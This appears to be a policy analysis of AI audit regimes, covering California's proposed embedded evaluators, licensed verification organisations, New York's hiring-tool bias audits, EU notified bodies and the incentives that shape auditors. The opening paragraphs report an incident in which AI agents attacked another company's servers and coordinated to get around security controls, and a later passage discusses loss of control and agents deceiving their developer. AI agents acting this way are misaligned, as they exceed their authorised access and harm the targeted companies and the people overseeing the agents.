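California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, on 7 December 2026. Under the bill, the state would assign "embedded evaluators" to work inside frontier developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development (Office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, 2026). Developers would also have to assess a model for catastrophic risk both before using it internally and before releasing it.

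Under existing laws, companies decide for themselves whether an incident is serious enough to report, a problem the evaluators could help with. Bauer-Kahan's office considers it unclear whether any incident of the past year met California's current threshold, including an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A lawyer quoted in Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) described hundreds of agents coordinating to get around security controls. Most of what the public knows about such incidents comes from the companies' voluntary reports.

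Illinois's SB 315 might not cover a similar case, because it counts loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. Agents that broke into another company's servers without hurting anyone might fall outside every part of the definition, unless they also deceived their developer in a way that raised catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would count any loss of control. AB 1 would expand California's definition and require a report within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were in imminent danger.

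An embedded evaluator could learn of an attack while the company's lawyers were still deciding whether the law required a report. The evaluator would need the right to see logs and attend meetings, because nobody can personally watch thousands of agents at work. If the state assigned evaluators, companies also couldn't choose the most lenient one. Rotating evaluators between companies might keep them from growing too sympathetic to the company they evaluate, though each new evaluator would need time to learn the systems.

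Unlike Illinois, California could act quickly on an evaluator's findings, because the bill would let the state's Office of Emergency Services suspend a model's training, use or release. Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, strongly supports the bill, assuming legislators fix its technical problems. Congress could still block it. Newsweek notes a possible conflict with the Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft that would override state laws on model development for three years. The FRONTIER Act's ban on state audit duties would probably also cover embedded evaluators.

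A narrower companion bill, SB 27, would require developers to report each month how they divided their computing power between reducing risk, research and development, and serving customers. An independent party would verify the figures. Checking a total against a data centre's records is much easier than deciding whether a framework is adequate. Classifying the uses would be difficult, since a training run that makes a model better at following instructions could count as safety work or as product development.

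## What existing audit duties have produced

The first frontier audits in Illinois are more than a year away, but two older laws already require yearly outside audits. The EU's Digital Services Act covers the largest online platforms and search engines, and New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire. The evidence so far is mostly about compliance, with very little on whether anyone is better off.

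### Large online services in Europe

The Digital Services Act applies its strictest duties to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Companies publish their user numbers every six months, and the European Commission designates the services that qualify. A company can dispute the count, as the fashion retailer Zalando did. It argued that only shoppers who saw products from its outside sellers should be included, but the EU's General Court rejected this in September 2025.

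A threshold based on reach can also cover an AI service, regardless of how much computing power its developer used. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, well over twice the threshold. But the Commission must also decide whether the service meets the act's definition of a search engine or platform, and it was still assessing this at the end of 2025.

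A designated company must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor grades compliance as "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Under the Commission's audit rules, a negative grade on one duty makes the whole opinion negative, so a negative opinion does not show how many duties the company failed. Within a month of receiving the auditor's recommendations, the company must adopt a report on how it will carry them out, or justify its refusal and describe what it will do instead. It later publishes the audit and its response, without the confidential parts.

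The first reports came out in November 2024, and the Big Four accounting firms wrote most of them. Some auditors declined to reach a conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, so the reports were least informative about the duties that most concerned the Commission. The criteria are also vague. A platform must take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against systemic risks, and an auditor without an accepted benchmark for such measures has to rely on the platform's own.

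In December 2025 the Commission issued its first fine under the act, €120 million against X, partly for a misleading verification badge and a poor archive of advertisements. It had opened the case in December 2023, almost a year before the first audit reports appeared, so the audits can't have prompted the case. The audit grades measure compliance with duties such as keeping the archive, so a platform could improve its grades without better protecting teenagers from harmful videos.

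### New York's hiring law

Local Law 144 is closer to the CV sorter. The final rule from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP, 2023) bars employers from using an automated employment decision tool unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates. The rule took effect on 5 July 2023, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*.

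The employer, which here would be the supermarket chain, has to arrange the audit because the city has no power over most of the companies that build these tools. But the chain first decides whether the law applies to it. The law covers a tool that "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists three ways a tool can meet that test: the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached on other grounds.

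If the chain interviews only the top fifty on the list, it needs an audit. A rival that told its recruiters to weigh the ranking and work experience equally would need no audit, even though the same program ranks its applicants. An outsider can't see how much weight a recruiter gives to a score.

| | Digital Services Act | Local Law 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 45 million monthly users in the EU | A tool that substantially assists or replaces a hiring or promotion decision |
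| Who applies it | The Commission, from published user numbers | The employer |
| Criteria | The act's duties, some of them vague | Selection rates by sex and race or ethnicity, with no pass mark |
| After a bad result | The company acts on the recommendations or justifies its refusal | No duty to change anything |
| Maximum penalty | 6% of worldwide turnover | $1,500 per violation per day |

### The impact ratio

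The New York audit compares how often a tool selects people from different groups:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool advances 30% of women and 50% of men, the ratio for women is 0.30 ÷ 0.50 = 0.6. Under the four-fifths rule, which is a rule of thumb rather than a legal limit, American employment regulators customarily treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination that deserves investigation. Local Law 144 doesn't impose this rule, so it allows an employer to publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

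For tools that give scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants. This can hide what happens at the top of the list. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply to the supermarket chain, and 260 men and 240 women score above the median. The ratio for women is 0.48 ÷ 0.52, or 0.92, which looks fine. But if the chain interviews only the top fifty applicants, and they are 35 men and 15 women, it interviews 7% of the men and 3% of the women. That is a ratio of 0.43, which an audit could miss even if it followed the formula exactly.

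### A search of 391 employers

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested whether job seekers could find the audits. They combined a list of employers that had hired Cornell University graduates with leading internship providers and employers from a pilot study. They removed those with no plausible connection to the city and drew a random sample of 391 from the rest. Between 24 October and 9 November 2023, 155 students searched the employers' websites and their LinkedIn and Indeed pages for up to 30 minutes per employer. The researchers then checked what the students had found and wrote to the employers to ask what the students had missed.

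| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

An employer for which the study found no audit might be breaking the law, but it might also not use such a tool, have decided that its tool was out of scope, or have hidden the page well. The study therefore doesn't show that 95% of employers broke the law. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which nobody outside the company can tell whether its silence is lawful. Of the 26 employers that completed the follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

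The study has other limits. Cornell graduates mostly go into professional jobs, so the sample is weak evidence about warehouses and shops. Because the students didn't submit applications, they couldn't see notices that employers send only to applicants. The search took place less than five months after the law took effect, when some employers may still have been looking for an auditor.

Even so, the search casts doubt on the idea behind the law, that informed applicants would avoid biased tools and so push employers towards fairer ones. Students trained for the task often gave up after clicking through 17 to 19 pages. An applicant who does find a report learns nothing about how biased the employer's human recruiters are, since no law requires employers to measure this. Employers also don't have to offer a human review unless another law requires it.

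### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find up to early November 2024. They found 116 audits, in 44 reports from 31 organisations. They found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies.

In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. The earlier study counted individual ratios rather than audits, so its finding that only nine of 386 were that low need not conflict with this. Those 386 ratios came from 13 reports, or about 30 per report, and the nine low ones could have come from as many as nine reports. A single low ratio among thirty may be due to chance, or the tool may disadvantage that group.

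The low ratios are at least evidence that some employers publish unflattering results, though others seem not to. Several auditors told researchers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it, and Wright and colleagues describe one employer that took down a report with ratios below 0.8 in two demographic areas. They couldn't establish why, and the employer may have stopped using the tool.

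Missing data are a bigger problem than missing reports. In 83% of the audits, the tool had assessed some applicants whose sex or race was unknown, and the auditor left them out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If a group has *n* known applicants, of whom the tool selected *s*, and another *x* applicants are of unknown background, the group's true selection rate lies in this range:

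s ÷ (n + x) ≤ selection rate ≤ (s + x) ÷ (n + x)

If the tool selected 45 of 100 known Black applicants and 50% of the most selected group, the published ratio would be 0.9. But if another 50 applicants were of unknown race, and all of them were Black and none was selected, the rate for Black applicants would be 45 ÷ 150, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.6. On this assumption, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues accept that this is an extreme case. When they assumed instead that the unknown applicants had the same mix of backgrounds as the known ones, the share fell to 28%, which is still a lot of uncertainty for a document that an employer may present as evidence that its tool is unbiased.

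About 16% of the reports used test data, which the rule allows when there isn't enough data on real applicants. In some cases, the auditor had generated applicants' scores with a random number function. In 54% of the audits, at least one ratio was above 1. That can't happen if the auditor divides by the rate of the most selected group, as the rule requires, so even this simple formula was open to different interpretations.

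For *Auditing Work* (2024), Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts during the law's first six months. The interviews help to explain such results. Auditors often had to persuade a reluctant software vendor to hand over data, because the law puts no duty on the vendor. Some guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, which the rules forbid. One client with no data on sex assumed an even split because about half the population is female. Another auditor said the guidance on choosing data was so thin that a dishonest auditor could pick rows with excellent results. These are recollections from people who agreed to talk, so they show what can go wrong but not how often.

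### Pooled results

The city also lets an auditor combine data from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose a tool screens applicants for two jobs, each with 100 male and 100 female applicants. For the warehouse job it selects 60 men and 30 women, and for the office job 30 men and 60 women. Each job has an impact ratio of 0.5. Across both jobs, the tool selects 90 of 200 men and 90 of 200 women, so the pooled ratio is 1.

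Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, obtained records of about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions from pymetrics, a company that screened applicants with online games. Across all positions, the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. No racial group's ratio was below 0.8.

The researchers then looked at each position separately and counted only gaps that were also statistically significant. Although the company had tried to remove bias from each model before using it, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 10.6% of the positions they could test, and those positions received 26% of all applications from Black people. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% and 15%. If the software had recommended both groups at the rate of the most selected group for those positions,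 about 11,500 more applications from Black people and 29,300 more from Asian people would have gone forward.

The data run from December 2018 to December 2022 and cover employers in many countries, so they can't show whether Local Law 144 has worked. But they show that an audit of pooled data can pass a tool that repeatedly disadvantages one group. Bommasani and colleagues recommend measuring each position separately, which seems right wherever there are enough applicants. Small employers would often have too few for the ratio to mean much, so pooling is reasonable if the auditor also publishes separate figures for the larger employers.

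### How the city checked

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DCWP had relied mainly on complaints. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% never reached the department, according to DLA Piper. One caller was told to complain to the employer.

DCWP had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the public posting. Their employer, DCI Consulting, sells these audits and produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues found.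 Nobody has tested these potential violations in a formal case.

All 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published an audit. The review therefore left out the far larger number that had posted nothing, so an employer that ignored the law was less likely to be examined than one that tried to comply but did so badly.

DCWP replied that it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. But it received so few complaints that it was unlikely to see such evidence. It agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints and more use of the city's technology office. It declined to study why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations without them. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave DCWP no power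 to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that DCWP had that power and rarely used it.

WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that DCWP has more money and staff under its new commissioner, Sam Levine, and advises companies to expect more aggressive enforcement generally. To apply this to hiring tools, DCWP could begin by asking a random sample of large employers which software they use and how.

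### Why publishing a result may not change it

An employer with a bad audit has a reason not to publish it. If the supermarket chain posts a ratio of 0.6, a rejected applicant's lawyer can use it in a discrimination case. If the chain posts nothing and the city notices, the fine for a single continuing violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 over a year. The total could be much higher if each applicant or job advertisement counts as a separate violation, which the law doesn't specify. Still, a lawyer could reasonably advise the chain that not posting the result would cost less.

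The law's designers expected this outside pressure to take the place of a pass mark. That pressure may now be weaker. Bommasani and colleagues note that a 2025 executive order called into question the federal government's use of the legal theory that employers can be liable for unequal results they did not intend. The four-fifths rule is based on that theory.

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance*, offer a theoretical model of the same problem. A vendor must reach a visible minimum of openness to sell its system, and separately decides how much to spend on reducing harm. Below the point where it has removed all harm, its effort is:

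e = (F ÷ k) × (H + A)

F is the size of the penalty, k is how quickly the cost of reducing harm rises, H reflects the evidence from the vendor's openness and its customers' monitoring, and A is the extra exposure from independent audits. (Burnat and Davidson use slightly different symbols.) A larger A increases the vendor's effort, which is the argument for audits. But A is multiplied by F, so if a harmful result carries no penalty, the vendor's effort is zero however thorough the audit.

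The model is an argument rather than evidence, and it leaves out managers who would fix a biased tool out of embarrassment. But it separates the duty to publish an audit from liability for its findings, which New York's law conflates. The city can fine an employer for failing to publish an audit, but it can't use this law to fine one for what the audit found. In Europe, a negative grade concerns a legal duty, which the Commission can enforce. Illinois is in between, since its Attorney General can act when an auditor reports a broken promise, but not when a company has kept a weak one.

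### Compliance and harm

The best evidence that New York's audits have changed conduct is anecdotal. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in the city but still used them elsewhere. Auditors told Groves and colleagues that the audits gave clients a single document about their AI system, which helped staff understand that they could have a say in how the company developed and used AI. One auditor described clients who at first denied a bad result but eventually accepted it.

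None of this shows that employers now discriminate less. The employer that gave up its tool presumably went back to human recruiters, who may be fairer or less fair than the software. Comparing successive audits doesn't show whether discrimination fell either. Gerchick and colleagues found matching 2024 reports for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, some of the later reports seemed to use data from the same period as the earlier ones, and few gave enough detail to tell whether the tool had changed.

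A better study would compare the same employers' jobs in New York City and New Jersey, before and after July 2023. If the gap in selection rates between groups narrowed in the city but not in New Jersey, Local Law 144 would be a plausible cause. Researchers would need applicants' records both from employers that published an audit and from those that never did. The pymetrics data show that vendors keep such records, but researchers obtained those data through an agreement with the company, and Local Law 144 would not have required it to share them.

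## Who the review bodies are and who oversees them

In New York, employers choose and pay their bias auditors, and auditors need no licence. This is common across AI assurance, which the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes as fragmented and largely ad hoc. Newer laws and bills set conditions for who may do this work, and some give a public authority the power to stop a bad assessor.

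### Five roles

A review regime needs someone to write the criteria, test systems against them, certify or report the result, supervise the assessors, and hear appeals. The main kinds of body divide these roles differently:

| Body | Writes criteria | Tests | Certifies or reports | Supervises assessors | Hears appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU notified body | No | Yes | Issues certificates | Only its subcontractors | Not specified |
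| IVO under the FRONTIER Act | Proposes its own methods | Yes | Signs a report on adequacy | Only its subcontractors | No |
| Registered auditor in California | Chooses from existing standards | Yes | Signs a report for the client | No | No |
| Government testing institute | Develops test methods | Yes | Reports findings | No | No |
| Expert panel | Advises | No | No | May advise on licences | No |
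| Supervising authority | Often sets minimum requirements | Can sometimes order a new assessment | No | Yes | Some disputes |

Notified bodies are mostly private testing and certification companies, and many already assess medical devices or machinery. They are used to checking documents, factories and quality systems, but may have to hire people who understand machine learning. IVOs would need specialists in areas such as biological weapons and cybersecurity. An accounting firm could register as an auditor in California, but it would probably be better at tracing who approved a decision than at finding a dangerous capability.

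Government testing institutes, such as CAISI in the United States and the UK AI Security Institute, can use classified information that private assessors can't see, but they don't normally issue certificates. Expert panels are cheaper and can draw on academics who wouldn't work for either a company or a government, but their members can't test every model themselves. The EU's scientific panel can warn the Commission about a dangerous model. The panel's chair and vice-chair took part in a November meeting of the AI Act's advisory forum (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The forum gives the Commission outside advice, and its members elected one co-chair to represent commercial views and another to represent non-commercial views.

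### When one body holds several roles

An IVO would propose its own benchmarks and test its clients against them. This keeps the tests current, but developers can compare IVOs' methods before hiring one, so an IVO that wants more clients has a reason to choose benchmarks that developers can pass. A regulator could reduce this problem by writing a common minimum test and letting IVOs add to it.

Combining testing with consulting is worse. Suppose an assessor advises the CV sorter's provider on how to remove bias and later finds that women still rank too low. Reporting this would mean criticizing its own advice. The AI Act bars notified bodies from consultancy that would compromise their independence, and California bars auditors from evaluating work they materially designed, developed or operated for the client.

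In Europe, the market surveillance authority both approves police and immigration authorities' biometric systems before use and checks them for faults afterwards. If it finds a serious fault, it may have to admit that its own assessment was wrong. A separate public office could do the first assessment and still keep sensitive police systems away from private companies, which is a reasonable aim.

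Appeals also need some independence from the body that made the original decision. Under Article 44 of the amended AI Act, as reproduced by Osborne Clarke, companies must be able to appeal against a notified body's decisions, but the article doesn't specify who hears the appeal. A body that reviews its own refusals may correct a clerical mistake but is unlikely to abandon a method it uses for every client. The FRONTIER Act's section on IVOs lets a developer respond to a report but doesn't provide a way to appeal the findings. Since a report can lead to an emergency order, it would be sensible to add a quick review by a different group of experts.

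### How a notified body gains and loses its authority

Articles 28 to 39 of the AI Act cover notified bodies. An organization that wants to become one applies to its country's notifying authority, which each member state must designate or establish. The authority assesses and monitors applicants unless the state gives that job to its national accreditation body. The authority can't sell assessments or consultancy, and the officials who decide on an application must not be the ones who assessed it.

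A body applying to carry out assessments must show that it is competent, has enough staff and can protect confidential information. It must be independent of the provider it assesses, the provider's competitors, and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. It also needs liability insurance, unless the member state takes on the liability or carries out the assessment itself. It can use subcontractors if the provider agrees, but remains responsible for their work.

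The authority then notifies the Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if the applicant has an accreditation certificate, and two months if it relies on other evidence. If nobody objects, the notified body can start work.

A provider can choose any notified body in the EU that covers its kind of system, so a lenient body in one country can attract clients from all the others. The member state that designated it may be reluctant to act against a successful local company. Article 37 therefore lets the Commission investigate a body's competence and ask the member state to correct the problem. If the member state doesn't, the Commission can suspend, restrict or withdraw the designation itself.

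When a notified body loses its designation, the certificates it properly issued can stay valid for nine months if a national authority confirms that the systems pose no risk and another notified body takes responsibility for them immediately. The new body has 12 months from the withdrawal to finish its assessment, and the authority can extend the certificates three months at a time, up to a further year. This protects providers that did nothing wrong, but customers may rely for almost two years on a certificate from the former notified body.

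Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 mentions national delays, so few bodies are likely to have been designated so far. Bodies that already assess products such as medical devices can also assess the AI requirements if the authorities have checked their independence and AI expertise. But they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, about six months before the rules for AI in products start to apply.

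### Licences under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act would have the new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security license IVOs. In the text from the US House of Representatives, an applicant must submit a plan covering its tests and metrics, how it will prescribe and check corrections, how its methods will keep up with new models, and the qualifications of its staff and subcontractors. The Under Secretary would also write rules on conflicts of interest and on disclosing an IVO's funding sources. Expert panels on particular catastrophic risks would advise on granting and revoking licences.

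Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of its plan is adequate "to ensure" that the models it assesses reach an acceptable level of risk mitigation. No assessor could honestly promise this today. Even METR, which has more experience than most, wasn't confident that its own methods would have detected a higher risk at Anthropic. The Under Secretary could therefore grant licences only by reading "ensure" loosely.

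An IVO would lose its licence for a misleading plan, a serious failure to follow the plan, loss of independence, obsolete methods or a breach of its legal duties. It would also lose its licence if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to carry out.

That exception rewards an IVO for reporting problems, which helps balance the developer's influence. It could also lead to very long reports. An IVO that lists 200 possible weaknesses has protected its licence against most future failures, but the developer may not be able to tell which five matter. Requiring the IVO to rank its findings would help.

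Another weakness of the bill is that very large developers need not hire an IVO until one year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with the capacity to accept work. If the bill became law on 1 March 2027, the licensing rules would be due by 28 August 2027. If the first suitable IVO then got its licence in March 2028, developers would have until March 2029 to hire one. If no IVO ever got a licence, the duty would never begin. If only one did, all the developers would have to use it, and revoking its licence would leave them without an assessor.

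### California's two laws and Virginia's study

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two California laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). SB 813 lets the state recognise expert auditors, while AB 1405 makes auditors register. Neither law requires an AI developer to commission an audit.

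Under the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how an auditor gains and loses IVO status. The criteria must cover technical expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the company being assessed. An IVO may charge that company market rates, but the fee can't depend on the result. The agency must consider grounds for suspension that include misrepresentation, poor documentation and lapses in cybersecurity. Working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies will help identify the standards.

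Earlier versions of the bill gave auditors and the state much more power, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). At first, the Attorney General would have designated private organisations for three years at a time to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. This would have made a certificate very valuable to developers, and so made them more tempted to look for a lenient certifier.

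A later version replaced these organisations with IVOs and created a state commission. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the commission would have written minimum compliance standards and more demanding safety standards. Legislators removed the commission in August. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed the change but still considered a California framework for IVOs premature. Under the final law, a court can consider an audit as evidence, but the audit doesn't settle the case. This is a better rule than the original presumption, because a developer with a good audit can still lose if it ignored a danger.

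AB 1405 covers auditors who check the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI developer or user needs to comply with California law. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct such an audit without registering (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). To register, an auditor submits its contact details, the laws it covers, any certifications, a description of up to 500 words, and its operating procedure, which the state publishes. Applicants don't have to pass a test, but registered auditors must use competent staff and follow rules on independence.

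Those rules prohibit any interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's judgement. A firm can't assign someone to an audit if they had an important role in its subject matter as the client's employee during the previous 12 months. Auditors also can't seek or accept a job with the client while working on the audit. An earlier version barred them from accepting one for 12 months afterwards. The final law has no such waiting period, so an auditor could sign a favourable report and start negotiating for a job with the client within days.

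The audit report goes to the client. It must describe the audit's limits, including any important gaps in access or evidence, and the auditor must keep the supporting documents for ten years. The auditor cannot fire employees for reporting misconduct. The agency can investigate such reports, and it can remove an auditor from the registry after giving the auditor a chance to fix or contest the problem. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's standards instead of some of the law's rules, and the state's accountancy board investigates them.

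The registry may get little use at first. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* analysis of the 2025 version explains that the bill was meant to prepare for audits that later laws might require. Creating the profession first makes sense if those laws pass, but if they don't, few companies will need to buy the audits.

Virginia has not yet decided whether to license IVOs. HB 797 directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study the matter and recommend legislation for licensing them under a new or existing agency. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027.

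### The client chooses and pays

Most of these rules ban fees that depend on the result, which stops a client from paying a bonus for a good report. But auditors still know that a critical report could lose them next year's contract.

Suppose an honest report would cost the auditor business worth B. If it hides the fault, a regulator checks its work with probability q and, having checked, discovers the fault with probability d. The auditor then loses L, the value of its licence and reputation. If it cares only about money, it reports honestly when:

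q × d × L > B

If B is $2 million, L is $10 million and d is 50%, the regulator would have to check more than 40% of reports. The other way to keep the auditor honest is to reduce B. If a public authority assigned the auditor's work and paid the same fee whatever the report said, the auditor would lose little by being honest, and a few checks might be enough.

Supporters of private auditing often point to accounting, where the fear of losing their reputation is supposed to stop auditors from approving bad accounts. The Transparency Coalition gives the example of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after approving the accounts of the energy company Enron. But that fear didn't prevent Andersen's bad audits, and the firm collapsed after investors had lost their money.

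### The experiment in Gujarat

The best test of these incentives comes from pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Many polluting factories there must have a private auditor measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. The factories used to choose and pay the auditor themselves.

Working with the regulator, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. The 240 in the control group kept the old system. For the other 233, the researchers changed several rules over two years:

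- They assigned auditors to factories at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of payment from the factory.
- Technical staff went back to some factories and repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (small particles in smoke), but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors' readings tended to be just below the limit, which suggests that many auditors had invented or adjusted them.

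Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some audit firms worked under both the old and new rules at the same time, and they reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement can't be explained only by more honest firms doing the work.

Factories under the new rules also reduced their emissions, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, or about a fifth of the typical spread between factories. The worst polluters made most of the reductions. This is stronger evidence than any available for New York's hiring audits, because the researchers measured the pollution itself as well as the paperwork and had a randomly chosen comparison group.

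### How far the result applies to AI

An AI auditor who depends on a developer for next year's contract has as much reason to please the client as a pollution auditor did. Better-paid auditors would probably be influenced too.

The size of the effect probably won't carry over to AI audits. A pollution inspector can put an instrument in the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. Some AI audits can be rechecked in a similar way. Someone with the CV sorter's records could recalculate its impact ratios, and a second auditor could check whether the head of safety approved a model on 17 March. For audits like these, random assignment and repeat checks should help a lot.

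An adequacy assessment is harder to repeat. If one assessor thinks a developer's safeguards are good enough and another disagrees, both may be honest, so the regulator can't easily punish the first for being wrong. It could still compare the evidence each collected and ask why if the first missed an important test.

Gujarat also had hundreds of factories and a regulator that could close them. A $1 million penalty gives a large AI developer much less reason to respond to an honest report than the threat of closure gives a factory. The experiment introduced the changes together, so it can't show exactly how much each contributed. A country that adopted central payment without the repeat checks shouldn't expect the same result.

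### The PIP breast implants

A European assessor also missed a serious fraud. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, filled many of its breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical material. Its notified body, the large German testing company TÜV Rheinland, had certified its quality system. By the time French inspectors discovered the fraud in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women had the implants.

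TÜV Rheinland made eight announced visits to PIP between 1998 and 2008. It never examined the company's business records or had the implants inspected, as the Court of Justice of the European Union recorded in *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017). PIP could prepare for each visit, and the assessor checked the documented production system while the factory used a different material. The delivery notes might have revealed this.

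The court decided that EU law gave notified bodies no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but required them to take all necessary steps once evidence suggested that a device might not comply. This rule was weak against fraud because an assessor did not have to look for evidence of a problem until some had already appeared. In 2021 a Paris appeal court nevertheless held TÜV Rheinland liable for negligence towards a group of the women.

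The EU now requires unannounced audits of many medical device manufacturers at least once every five years. The AI Act doesn't expressly require notified bodies to include unannounced visits in their periodic audits.

Like PIP, an AI provider could submit one version of its model for assessment and sell another. But surprise checks are easier with software. The notified body could buy access to the CV sorter under an ordinary customer's name, send it a few thousand test CVs and compare the rankings with those from the approved version. It should do this without waiting for a complaint.

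The PIP case also shows why review bodies need oversight. TÜV Rheinland was an established company with a public designation, and its work was still flawed for years. Under EU medical device law, experts from the Commission and other member states now help assess an applicant before its country designates it as a notified body. The AI Act leaves that first assessment to one country, though the others can object.

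### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | How it helps | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public body assigns the auditor | The client can't reward leniency with another contract | Few qualified auditors to choose from |
| Pooled fees | The auditor doesn't depend on the client for payment | Clients may resist paying for thorough audits |
| Rotation | A new auditor can find what the last one missed | Each new auditor must learn the client's systems |
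| Repeat audits | Auditors risk being caught | Expensive, and difficult where judgements differ |
| Auditor liability | Carelessness costs the auditor money | Slow, and potentially ruinous after a catastrophe |

Assignment and pooled fees work best together. If a public body chose the auditor but the client still negotiated the fee, the client could demand a cheap, shallow audit. If the client paid into a pool but chose the auditor, it could still reward leniency with future work. A regulator would also have to set the fee high enough for a proper audit, or assigned auditors would cut corners even without pressure from the client.

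Rotation alone does less to keep auditors independent, because a firm that expects to lose a client after three years still wants that client's praise when it approaches the next one. With three auditors and five developers, every firm would soon be auditing the same developers again. Frequent rotation would also waste knowledge, because an auditor could need months to understand how a developer trains and uses its models. Changing the lead auditor every few years while keeping part of the team may be a reasonable compromise.

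Repeat audits are the most useful addition to the current American designs. The FRONTIER Act already lets the Under Secretary order a new assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings. But the Act doesn't require that a different IVO do the work, and an IVO that checks its own report will probably confirm it. The Under Secretary should choose a second IVO and send it a random sample of findings and any that look suspicious.

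The bill would remove most of the benefit of holding IVOs liable. A licensed IVO would be immune from claims for losses caused by a catastrophic risk in a model it had assessed. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct, which the claimant must prove by clear and convincing evidence. If an IVO knowingly ignored a danger and the model then destroyed $5 billion of property without hurting anyone, the property's owners couldn't sue the IVO.

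Some protection is reasonable because an IVO with $20 million in revenue couldn't pay for a disaster of that size, and insurers might refuse to cover it. Full liability could therefore leave developers with no assessor. A cap on liability would be better than near-total immunity. For example, an IVO might owe up to five times its fee for gross negligence, which is enough to matter to its managers but small enough to insure.

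Assessors that charge nothing can also depend on developers. Non-profits need access to unreleased models, which a developer can withdraw after a harsh review. In a comment on *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, a member of Redwood, an AI safety research group, wrote that losing official relationships with developers would be unwelcome but wouldn't threaten the organisation's existence. An assessor that mainly does such reviews would have more to lose. A legal right of access would reduce this pressure, regardless of who pays for the review.

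### Public or private assessors for a few developers

Khan argues for public assessment on the grounds that a government could handle the few frontier developers itself, but this doesn't extend to the thousands of companies that might need an audit of hiring software. Having so few frontier developers also makes private assessors more dependent on each client. An IVO with two of them as clients could get half its income from each, so losing one would threaten its business. This gives it a much stronger incentive to please its clients than an auditor with fifty would have.

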